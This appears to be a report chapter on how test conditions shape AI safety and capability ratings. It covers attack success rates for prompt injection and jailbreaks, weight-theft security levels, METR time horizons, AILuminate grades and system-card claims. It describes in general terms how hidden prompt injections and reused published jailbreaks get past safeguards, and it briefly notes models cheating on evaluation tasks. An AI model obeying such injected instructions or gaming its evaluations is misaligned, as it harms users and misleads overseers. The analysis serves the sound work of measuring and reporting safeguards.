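An RC3 label means that a door survived a test attack, whereas SL3 is a list of defences that experts think would be enough. A company can adopt them all without anyone trying to steal the weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who agreed much more about the three weaker categories of attacker than about the two strongest. It also warns that its scores may be too low, since states keep many of their methods secret and most of their attacks never become public.

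The scores describe a single operation. If each attempt has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, one attempt will probably fail, but twenty attempts have a 64 percent chance of at least one success. A company that describes the attacker but not the number of attempts leaves out a large part of the risk.

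The levels do make it easy to say what a rating excludes. A developer that claims SL3 does not claim to protect its weights from a state that has made stealing them a priority. RAND also left out misuse of a model by people with legitimate access, including jailbreaks. A company could protect its weights well enough for SL5 and still offer a chatbot that any customer could persuade to give harmful help.

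Claims about a chatbot's safeguards depend in turn on how secure its weights are. Safeguards such as a filter on the company's servers do nothing once a thief is running the model elsewhere, so these claims assume that the attacker does not have the weights. The security level indicates which attackers that assumption is reasonable for.

RAND later adapted the levels to research ideas, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* calls that framework "conditional rather than prescriptive", meaning it describes the security an idea would probably need against a given attacker. Somebody else has to decide which attacker to prepare for, just as a planner in Karlsruhe has to work out which class of window a house needs.

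### What a door cannot teach about a chatbot

Much of the burglary standard would work for AI safeguards. A label could name the attacker's tools, for example "the public app and any software available free online". It could count only the hours testers spent attacking, list the kinds of attack they did not try, and state whether they used the app, the developer interface or a copy of the model they could retrain. Attack success rates vary a great deal with these conditions.

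The comparison fails when one attacker's work helps the next. The burglar assumed in an RC2 rating needs at least three minutes for every window, even after opening a hundred like it. Opening 1,000 windows would take at least 50 hours, and the burglar would have to carry tools to each one and risk arrest every time. Suppose an expert spends the same 50 hours finding a jailbreak and posts it online. If pasting it into a chatbot takes ten seconds, 1,000 unskilled people can use it with less than three hours of work in total.

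RAND notes that a state might spend $500,000 developing or buying a way to break into a web browser, but can then reuse it many times, so each further attack costs much less. A published jailbreak gives amateurs the same advantage for free. "Amateur" is therefore a poor description of an attacker unless the label also states whether the amateurs could use jailbreaks found by others.

An AI company that learns of a jailbreak can change its chatbot for every customer at once, an advantage over window makers, who cannot strengthen windows already installed. The company can also close the accounts of people it catches using the jailbreak. Both measures take time, and neither helps if the company doesn't know about the jailbreak or has let people download the model.

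The smart-card method deals with copied attacks better than the burglary classes do, because it scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. O'Donoghue similarly warns that each phone can have its own secret key, so stealing one key is not a catastrophe unless the thief has also found an easy way to get the others. A chatbot label could also separate the two kinds of effort: "Experts needed 50 hours to find a jailbreak; a beginner could repeat it in ten seconds." Given only the first figure, a school choosing a homework helper might think its pupils would need 50 hours too.

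## How AI results change with the conditions of the test

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, hoping the system will follow them. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 against such attacks and published the results in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacks had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases, or 57.1 percent with extra safeguards switched on.

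The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get past a safeguard, or the share of targets for which the safeguard fails within a stated number of attempts. For Opus 4.6, the rate was 0, 17.8, 57.1 or 78.6 percent, depending on the setting, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

The setting also matters in ordinary conversation. According to Anthropic's system card for a later model, Opus 5, the model handled harmful requests better in the company's own app than through the interface for outside developers. The app adds written safety instructions to each conversation, and the developer interface was tested without any. A business that builds a product on Opus 5 can't assume the app's results apply to that product.

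### One attempt or a hundred

The earlier formula for repeated attempts to steal a model's weights, P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, also works for repeated attacks on a chatbot. P is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and p is the chance that any single attempt does. The formula assumes that the result of one attempt does not change the chance of success on the next. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, the attacker's chance of getting through is 18 percent after 10 attempts, passes 50 percent at the 35th, and reaches 87 percent after 100.

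A small percentage is therefore ambiguous if the label omits k, the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. If the rate were 2 percent for a single attempt, the formula would give 26 percent within 15. The label "Attack success rate: 2 percent" would be accurate in both cases.

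Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a good result, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample and the true rate were 2.3 percent, a test of this size would find no successes about one time in twenty.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. Gray Swan tested an earlier model, Opus 4.5, with attacks it considered very strong. The table compares the results in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* with the formula's predictions based on the first result.

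| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is close at 10 attempts but greatly overestimates attackers' success at 100. One likely reason is that the 4.7 percent is an average over easy and hard targets. Suppose that 20 of 100 targets can be broken into on 10 percent of attempts, and the other 80 can never be broken into. The average success rate for one attempt is 2 percent, as in the first example. After 10 attempts on each target, attackers will have broken into about 13 of them. After 100 attempts, they will have broken into all 20 weak targets, compared with the 87 that the formula predicts.

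The average is not much use to someone who owns one of the 20 weak targets. A developer that can tell which kinds of task are weak should report their results separately, as Anthropic did for coding and graphical interfaces.

Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker, who may learn from each failure. Testers can't tell from the success rate for one attempt which effect will be stronger, so they have to measure the rate at larger numbers of attempts too. Some developers do this. In a comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic gave results at several attempt counts for its model Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5.

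### Ten minutes or seven hours

A count of attempts doesn't measure the effort put into each one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured attackers' time instead. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts searched for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in this case about biology. They took about 10 minutes to find one for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one.

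The experts defeated both models, so a label that gave only the outcome would make the models look equally weak. The later model took about forty times as much work to defeat, which could deter a casual attacker but perhaps not a determined one.

The result can also depend on how long the test runs. The institute would have recorded the later model as unbroken if it had stopped after five hours, and both models as unbroken if it had stopped after five minutes.

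The hours also depend on who the testers are and whether they can change their approach when an attempt fails. Defences that developers tested only against fixed attacks have done much worse against attackers who adapt.

### One right answer or sixteen

An attacker needs to succeed only once, but someone who relies on a model for routine work needs it to succeed every time. Most published scores are for a single try, so they do not show how often the model will get a whole series of similar jobs right.

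*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as the names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times without search or other tools.

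Suppose a model gets a question right five times out of six. The same six answers give three scores:

- **One try:** the chance that a randomly chosen answer is right is 5/6, or 83 percent.
- **At least one of four:** any four of the six answers must include a right one, so the score is 100 percent.
- **All four of four:** there are 15 ways to choose four answers from six, and 5 of them avoid the wrong answer, so the score is 5/15, or 33 percent.

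The strictest score in the exam extends this to a whole family. It is the chance that a model is right on all sixteen tries, four for each of the four questions. The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try, but averaged 86 percent on this measure. These are the results for four of the 18 models:

| Model | One try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
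| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The four models are almost impossible to tell apart on the middle measure. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer has to be right.

As with attacks, a buyer can't calculate the strict score from the single-try score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread evenly over all the questions, its single-try score of 97.8 percent would have meant a strict score of only 70 percent over sixteen tries. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model got wrong every time and half to questions it got wrong on only some tries. Repeating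 a question and comparing the answers can expose an unreliable result, but it won't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

Scores also depend on what counts as a failure. Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6 percent of tries, and the researchers counted these refusals as failures because the questions were harmless. Without that penalty, its strict score would have been 67.4 percent instead of 63.0. A customer who wants a finished answer would agree with that choice, but someone worried about false answers might prefer to count refusals separately.

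None of these percentages is a general error rate. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, so the exam is harder for AI than a random set of easy questions. They also removed the originals that fewer than three of four people solved. Even then, individual people got 90.8 percent of the remaining originals right, which is lower than the best models' scores on a single try. Nobody tested whether a person could get all sixteen right.

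### Low effort or high effort

Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. Higher effort usually takes longer and costs more. On the strict measure in Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1 percent at low effort and 80.5 percent at high effort.

The gain depended heavily on the kind of question. High effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1 to 97.5 percent in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent in questions about what a picture shows. A company that uses the model to read photographs would therefore get little for the extra cost.

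Changing the effort setting can also change which model scores higher. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra beat the older GPT-6 Astra by 92.4 percent to 83.4. At low effort, the older model fell only 2.5 points, to about 81 percent, while the newer one fell between 18 and 20 points, to below 75. A buyer who chose the newer model for its high score and then ran it at low effort to save money would have done better with the older one.

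Effort is one part of elicitation, and how much elicitation a test needs depends on the claim. If a developer claims that a model can't help with something dangerous, a low-effort test is weak evidence because an attacker may be able to turn the effort up, so the highest score may be the right one to report. If the developer claims that a model is good at bookkeeping, the test should use the setting that customers will get, and the highest score may be misleading.

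### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a capability measure called the "50%-time horizon", whose name includes some of its conditions. It is the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes rather than how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

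METR measures a model's horizon in four steps:

1. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and uses the typical time of those who succeed. For some tasks, it relies on estimates instead.
2. It tries the model on a small set of tasks, chooses software that gives the model suitable tools, and fixes problems that would make it fail for irrelevant reasons.
3. It runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and on the amount of text. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated to get a good score.
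4. It fits a curve to the results to predict the chance of success for a task of any length.

If t is the time a human expert needs and h is the model's 50 percent horizon, the curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and P is one half, whatever the value of b.

OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted on the discussion site LessWrong. These two points fix b at about 0.8, and the rest of the curve follows:

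| Chance of success | Length of task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 12.5 hours (calculated) |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 99% | About half a minute (calculated) |

A seller could honestly claim that GPT-5 can do tasks of 12 hours, 2 hours or half a minute, depending on the chance of success chosen. The half-minute figure, for a 99 percent chance, is the least certain. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

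Even the 80 percent figure depends partly on how a model does on very hard tasks. *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. A model that improves on very hard tasks can therefore end up with a shorter 80 percent horizon, because the improvement flattens the whole curve.

A model that succeeds "half the time" can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. For tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For many of these tasks, trying again after a failure would not have helped.

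Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the 50 percent horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed harder tasks because its earlier set was unreliable for measurements above 16 hours, much as a pressure gauge can't measure the strength of a fabric that withstands more pressure than the gauge can show.

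The way testers run a model can affect the result as much as the success threshold does. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra had to answer without first writing out its reasoning, and its 50 percent horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The tasks were different from METR's, so the gap between this figure and 27 hours does not show how much written reasoning helps. But both figures are "50 percent time horizons" of leading models from 2026, and someone who saw only the numbers might think one was a mistake.

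### How exact the hours are

A model's time horizon depends on which tasks METR includes. About 15 percent of the tasks in its earlier set are public. Leaving them out barely changes most models' 50 percent horizons, but *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that it cut Opus 4.6's by 40 percent. The model had scored very well on one group of public tasks, apparently without cheating. The 80 percent horizons changed for more of the models and got shorter for most of the recent ones.

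The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a consistent error in those times, as large as the normal difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed would lengthen the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. So METR's measure, like a furnace rating, is more useful for comparing models to see how fast they are improving than for establishing the exact length of task any one model can do.

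Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

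### Two hours of what?

METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check. The people timed on them were new to each task, like freelancers on the first day of a job. Someone who already knew the project might work much faster. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores are substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is checked automatically.

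OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents performed very differently on different kinds of its own work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026), the agents completed 79 percent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. A label with the claim "Completes 79 percent of AI research tasks" would wrongly apply the result for training-run checks to the other kinds of work.

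In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that such differences make the best-known charts of AI progress misleading. Naam compared models' 80 percent horizons on companies' internal work with estimates for the same models on METR's scale. The METR-scale estimates were 33 times as long as the internal horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

The exact ratios are uncertain, partly because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a general index of AI ability rather than using METR measurements. Internal work may also include tasks that nobody could have completed, which would shorten the companies' horizons for reasons that have little to do with the models. But the direction of the difference agrees with METR's finding about messy tasks and with a test by the research group Epoch AI, which gave six models real tasks from its own work.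 Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, not even the two at the top of Epoch's ability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

A model can have a 27-hour time horizon on METR's tasks and still fail to meet an employer's standard. An employer deciding how much work to give the model needs to know how closely the tested tasks resemble the job, how often the model has to succeed, and who will check the result.

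### What readers would get wrong

The table gives one example for each condition, with a mistake that a reader could easily make if a label left it out.

| Condition | Effect on the result | Likely mistake if the label omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts at coding, but succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt in a graphical interface | Assuming that a model which resists attacks in one product resists them in every product |
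| Safeguards | Extra safeguards cut the 78.6% to 57.1% | Expecting the lower rate from a product without those safeguards |
| Number of attempts | Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt and 63% at 100 | Thinking that a persistent attacker will fail about 95% of the time |
| Attackers' time | Experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one model and more than seven hours for another | Treating the two models as equally weak, or trusting a model that survived a short test |
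| Consistency | Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on one try and 63.0% when all 16 answers had to be right | Relying on the model for a long series of similar jobs |
| Treatment of refusals | Opus 5.5's strict score was 63.0% with refusals counted as failures and 67.4% without that penalty | Reading every failure as a wrong answer |
| Reasoning effort | Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score was 63.1% at low effort and 80.5% at high effort | Expecting the high score from the cheaper setting |
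| Success threshold | GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% | Trusting the model with any two-hour task |
| Choice of tasks | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40% without the public tasks | Treating the horizon as a fixed property of the model |
| Type of work | OpenAI's agents completed 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models | Assuming that skill at one research job carries over to another |

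## What AI labels and developers' reports state today

In June 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5 as "made safe for general use". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It kept the blocks on subjects such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

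The change may well have been an improvement, since refusing to help a student with cell biology protects nobody. But customers could read "safe for general use" as describing Fable 5 both before and after the change. If the announcement had included a dated rating describing the safeguards, customers could have seen that the rating applied to an earlier setup.

### "Robust", "strong" and "best aligned"

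For a later version, Anthropic promises "robust safeguards for cybersecurity and biology" on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, but calls them "strong" in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A reader can't tell whether "robust" means more than "strong", or how long the safeguards would hold off an attacker.

The two pages explain that when a safeguard flags a question, the system often passes it to a less capable model. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without all of Fable's restrictions. The pages don't state how often the safeguards miss a dangerous question. The product page refers readers to the system card for test results.

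The Hindi version of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the world's most intelligent and best aligned. "Aligned" means that a model behaves as people intend. "Best" implies a comparison, so a reader would need to know which other models OpenAI considered and which tests it used.

### Developers' grades for their own models

OpenAI also grades its models on dangerous abilities. Its *Safety overview* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The overview explained in plain language that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

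In November, OpenAI graded two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it rated both "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. It rated only Astra "High" for AI self-improvement.

Unlike the classes for doors and raincoats, these grades rise as the model's abilities become more dangerous. They also describe what the model can do, not how well the safeguards contain it. A "Critical" model behind good safeguards could be safer to offer the public than a "High" model with none, so a customer needs separate information about the safeguards.

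### How AILuminate produces its grades

MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, publishes a set of grades meant for people outside the field. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), MLCommons' Peter Mattson describes the goal as grades "that a nonexpert can actually understand". The benchmark, AILuminate, turns a chatbot's answers into a grade in four steps:

1. Testers send the chatbot prompts from twelve hazard categories. They include physical hazards such as violent crime, non-physical ones such as defamation, and contextual ones such as bad medical advice.
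2. A group of AI models, called safety evaluators, decides which answers violate MLCommons' written standard.
3. MLCommons compares the share of violating answers with that of a reference model. It creates this reference by combining the results of the two best performers among small models that anyone can download, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters.
4. The chatbot gets a grade for each hazard and one overall.

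MLCommons uses five grades. The table shows the rule for each, with an example in which the reference model gives violating answers to 2 percent of the prompts.

| Grade | Rule | Violating answers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of answers violate the standard | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference model's share | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
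| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Over 6% |

"Excellent" is the only grade with a fixed standard; the others depend on the reference model. A chatbot with 1.6 percent violating answers would be "Good" in this example. If MLCommons later adopted a better reference model, with 1 percent violating answers, the same chatbot would drop to "Fair" without having changed. A "Very Good" chatbot could give nine violating answers per 1,000 prompts. The grades are therefore more useful for comparing chatbots tested against the same reference than for judging how safe any of them is.

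The evaluators' mistakes matter most at the top of the scale. If they wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 500, even a faultless chatbot would miss "Excellent". AIwire also reports that a chatbot's answers vary randomly between runs, which adds to the uncertainty.

AILuminate tests one prompt and one answer at a time. MLCommons excludes hazards that appear only in longer exchanges, such as bias. A parent choosing a homework helper would not learn from the grade how the chatbot behaves an hour into a conversation with an upset teenager.

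Despite these limits, the AILuminate grades resemble the fire grades of 1903 in that a specialist can look up the test conditions for each grade. The programme has also grown. Its benchmarks now include 59,624 prompts and 477 images, and it has tested 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. The main safety test is available in English, French and Chinese.

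### The same chatbots under attack

The main AILuminate test uses ordinary prompts, so MLCommons developed a separate benchmark for jailbreaks. Testers measure a chatbot's safety score, then repeat the test with widely known jailbreaks. MLCommons calls the difference between the two results the Resilience Gap and reports it for each hazard and overall.

MLCommons found that all 39 models tested did worse under attack than on the ordinary test. A good grade on the main benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how a chatbot will respond to someone trying to misuse it.

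A label that gives only the Resilience Gap can mislead. Suppose chatbot A answers 99 percent of ordinary prompts safely and 89 percent under attack, while chatbot B falls from 85 percent to 80. B has the smaller gap, 5 points against 10, but gives nearly twice as many unsafe answers under attack. Buyers need the score under attack as well as the gap.

Buyers also need to know which chatbot earned the score. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* covers publicly available systems from leading vendors, but MLCommons removed their names from the results, so a school can't use them to choose a product. Three systems got a safety grade of "Very Good" and none got "Excellent". Researchers can still use the results to see how the industry is doing.

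A test that uses known jailbreaks is easier to repeat, and it simulates an attack by an amateur who searches online for a method. It is less informative about attacks by an expert who invents new methods. A developer can also block the published jailbreaks without fixing the weakness behind them.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. Its researchers estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each model into helping with a chemical, biological or cyber attack, then ranked the models from least to most secure.

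The rank is a grade, but a cost published with its test conditions is a rating. Money is a convenient unit because it can combine the attacker's time, skill and computing in one figure, and most people understand it. The figure needs a date because a published jailbreak can cut the cost to almost nothing.

### Singapore's chatbot information card

In May 2026 Singapore's government was discussing "nutrition labels" with technology companies. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’* (2026), the labels would show the intended uses and limitations of consumer apps with AI features. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, said the government might start with a voluntary scheme and see how effective it was.

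That month Cassandra Lee, a member of parliament, asked how the labels would change people's behaviour rather than just describe the product. The ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that it was exploring the idea with IMDA, the country's media and communications regulator.

The government launched a narrower scheme in July. Under new voluntary guidelines, companies that offer chatbots to the public should publish a "chatbot info card" in plain language. The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’* (2026) lists what the card should cover:

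- the chatbot's capabilities and limitations
- safety and reliability practices
- how the company uses and protects data
- how to report concerns

The guidelines apply to general-purpose chatbots and to the assistants that banks, airlines and shops offer their customers. Google, Meta and the bank DBS are among the organisations that will issue cards within twelve months, according to Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency. Some cards may therefore not appear until July 2027.

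The info card gives companies a common place to put information, but it is not a grade or rating. Its value will depend on what they write there. A company could fill in "safety and reliability practices" with "We test for harmful answers before every release", which describes a practice but gives no load, endpoint or result. It could instead write "Twenty testers spent 40 hours each trying to get dangerous instructions and succeeded on 4 of 50 requests".

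IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* has sections on updating the card and recording its version. This could solve the problem with Fable 5, whose safeguards changed without a change of name. The guidelines also include suggested disclosures and a sample card, and let companies adjust how much they disclose.

Teo compared the card to a medicine label. Their formats are similar, since both put scattered information in one place. But the dose on a medicine label usually rests on trials that a regulator has examined, and a voluntary card does not have that support unless someone checks the company's statements. In September, Lee asked MDDI whether the government was considering mandatory disclosures for sensitive uses of AI, such as healthcare and services for children (MDDI, 2026).

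### Safeguard claims in system cards

System cards are the closest equivalent to ratings because they describe actual tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections for jailbreaks that use a fixed set of prompts and jailbreaks that develop over several turns. It also reports tests of how the model responds to users under 18.

Google DeepMind spreads safety information over more than one document. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to provide "essential information", including how the developer reduces risks and how the model performs on safety. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, for a slightly earlier model. A customer who wants to know about a particular danger has to find the right kind of report for the right version.

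A short claim in a system card can still leave out most of what a rating would include. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says in its summary that Fable has extra safeguards that "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in risky fields such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that it has applied "our strongest safeguards yet".

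The table shows which of the eight parts of a complete claim appear in each of these two sentences. For comparison, it includes a result from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio is an outside organisation that tests AI models for biological risks. Its testers asked for help with evading screening, presumably the checks that suppliers run on orders for synthetic DNA. "Not stated" means the part is missing from the claim itself, though it may appear elsewhere in the same system card.

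| Part | Anthropic on Fable 5.1 | OpenAI on GPT-6.2 | SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Preventing "certain tasks" in fields such as biology and cybersecurity | Strength of the safeguards | Refusing to help someone evade screening |
| Item tested | Names Fable 5.1 but no test | Names GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol but no test | Several pre-release variants of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Preparation | Extra safeguards on | New safeguards on | Safeguards as in the public product; other variants had some or all biological safeguards off |
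| Load | Not stated | Not stated | A benchmark of requests about evading screening |
| Procedure | Not stated | Not stated | Outside testers compared variants before the public release |
| Endpoint | Not stated | Not stated | The model does not refuse |
| Result | "Prevent" | "Strongest … yet" | Variants with the public safeguards refused throughout |
| Uses to which the result applies | General users of Fable, not users of Mythos | Not stated | The variants tested; a technical report gives the limitations |

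Anthropic's word "prevent" sounds absolute, and no test could justify an absolute claim. The phrase "certain tasks" leaves the covered tasks unspecified, so if Fable 5.1 helps with something dangerous, a reader can't tell from the sentence whether a safeguard failed or the task was never covered.

OpenAI's phrase "strongest safeguards yet" compares the new safeguards with the company's old ones. The same system card reports that jailbreak resistance got worse in some respects, and that OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz praises the company for reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly solved. The new safeguards could still be OpenAI's strongest if the filters around the models improved while the models themselves became easier to jailbreak.

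SecureBio's tests show why that distinction matters. OpenAI gave the testers early access on 26 October, including to a variant with the outer biological filters switched off. This variant rarely refused requests for help evading screening, unlike earlier OpenAI models tested the same way. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

The variants with the full public safeguards refused every time. If SecureBio had tested only those, it would have recorded a perfect result and missed that the model itself contributed little to it. Anyone who got past the outer filters would have met almost no further resistance. A label for a product with several layers of safeguards should therefore give a result for the whole system and, where possible, another with the outer layer turned off.

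The result is still narrow, because the benchmark covers only one kind of request.

Reports of capability tests should also state whether safeguards were on. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it, but the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards. The institute says in the summary that the results don't reflect what the models do with those safeguards on, as they are for the public. Without that statement, a reader might conclude that any customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company.

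### Proposals for fuller reporting

In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting AI evaluations that starts with chemical and biological tests. It is meant to help developers present their results and help outsiders decide whether a report has enough detail for them to judge the test. It includes a three-page template.

STREAM is like the list of twelve items that ISO requires in a report on hydrostatic head, but without the instructions for running the test. Two developers could follow STREAM and still use tests of very different difficulty, though readers would have a better chance of noticing the difference.

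*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposes making fuller reporting a condition of publication at NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. The proposal covers claims that a highly capable model is safe enough to release, below a danger threshold or adequately safeguarded. It covers a benchmark score only when researchers use the score to support such a claim, for example to argue for releasing the model.

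They give five example claims and compare what a reader needs in order to check each one with what developers typically leave out:

| Example claim | What a reader needs | What is typically missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a benchmark called HarmBench | Prompts, judging method, model version, scoring rules | Prompts, instructions for the raters, reasons for the threshold |
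| Training on human feedback cut toxic answers by 80% | Training settings, the model that scored answers during training, test process, original model | The scoring model and the test process |
| Outside testers found no added weapons risk above the threshold | Test protocol, threshold and the reasons for it, scope of the test | The protocol and the reasons for the threshold |
| The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreaks, the model's written principles, scoring rules, model version | The jailbreaks and the scoring rules |
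| The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and independent access |

The table describes typical gaps but not how often each occurs. HarmBench is also an odd example for the claim about harmful prompts, because its prompts are public. The claim fits developers' private test sets better.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that AI research wrongly makes low-stakes results easier to check than high-stakes ones. Outsiders can often rerun a test of image recognition, but not the tests a company uses to justify releasing a powerful model. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organisations evaluated the model. But Anthropic redacted key sections, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety results.

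The proposal would require researchers to list every safety claim in a paper, with its scope and the evidence needed to check it. How strong a claim they could make would depend on who can see that evidence:

- **Public:** Anyone can get the prompts, code and scoring rules and rerun the test. The claim gets full weight.
- **Controlled:** A confidential panel or approved auditors examine the evidence, and the public gets a summary. The claim can be strong but needs qualification.
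- **Restricted:** Nobody outside can examine the evidence. Researchers may mention the claim as background but can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

The NeurIPS proposal would require a developer that keeps information confidential to make a weaker claim. This is stricter than the UK's plans for construction products, which would let a manufacturer keep some evidence confidential without weakening its claim.

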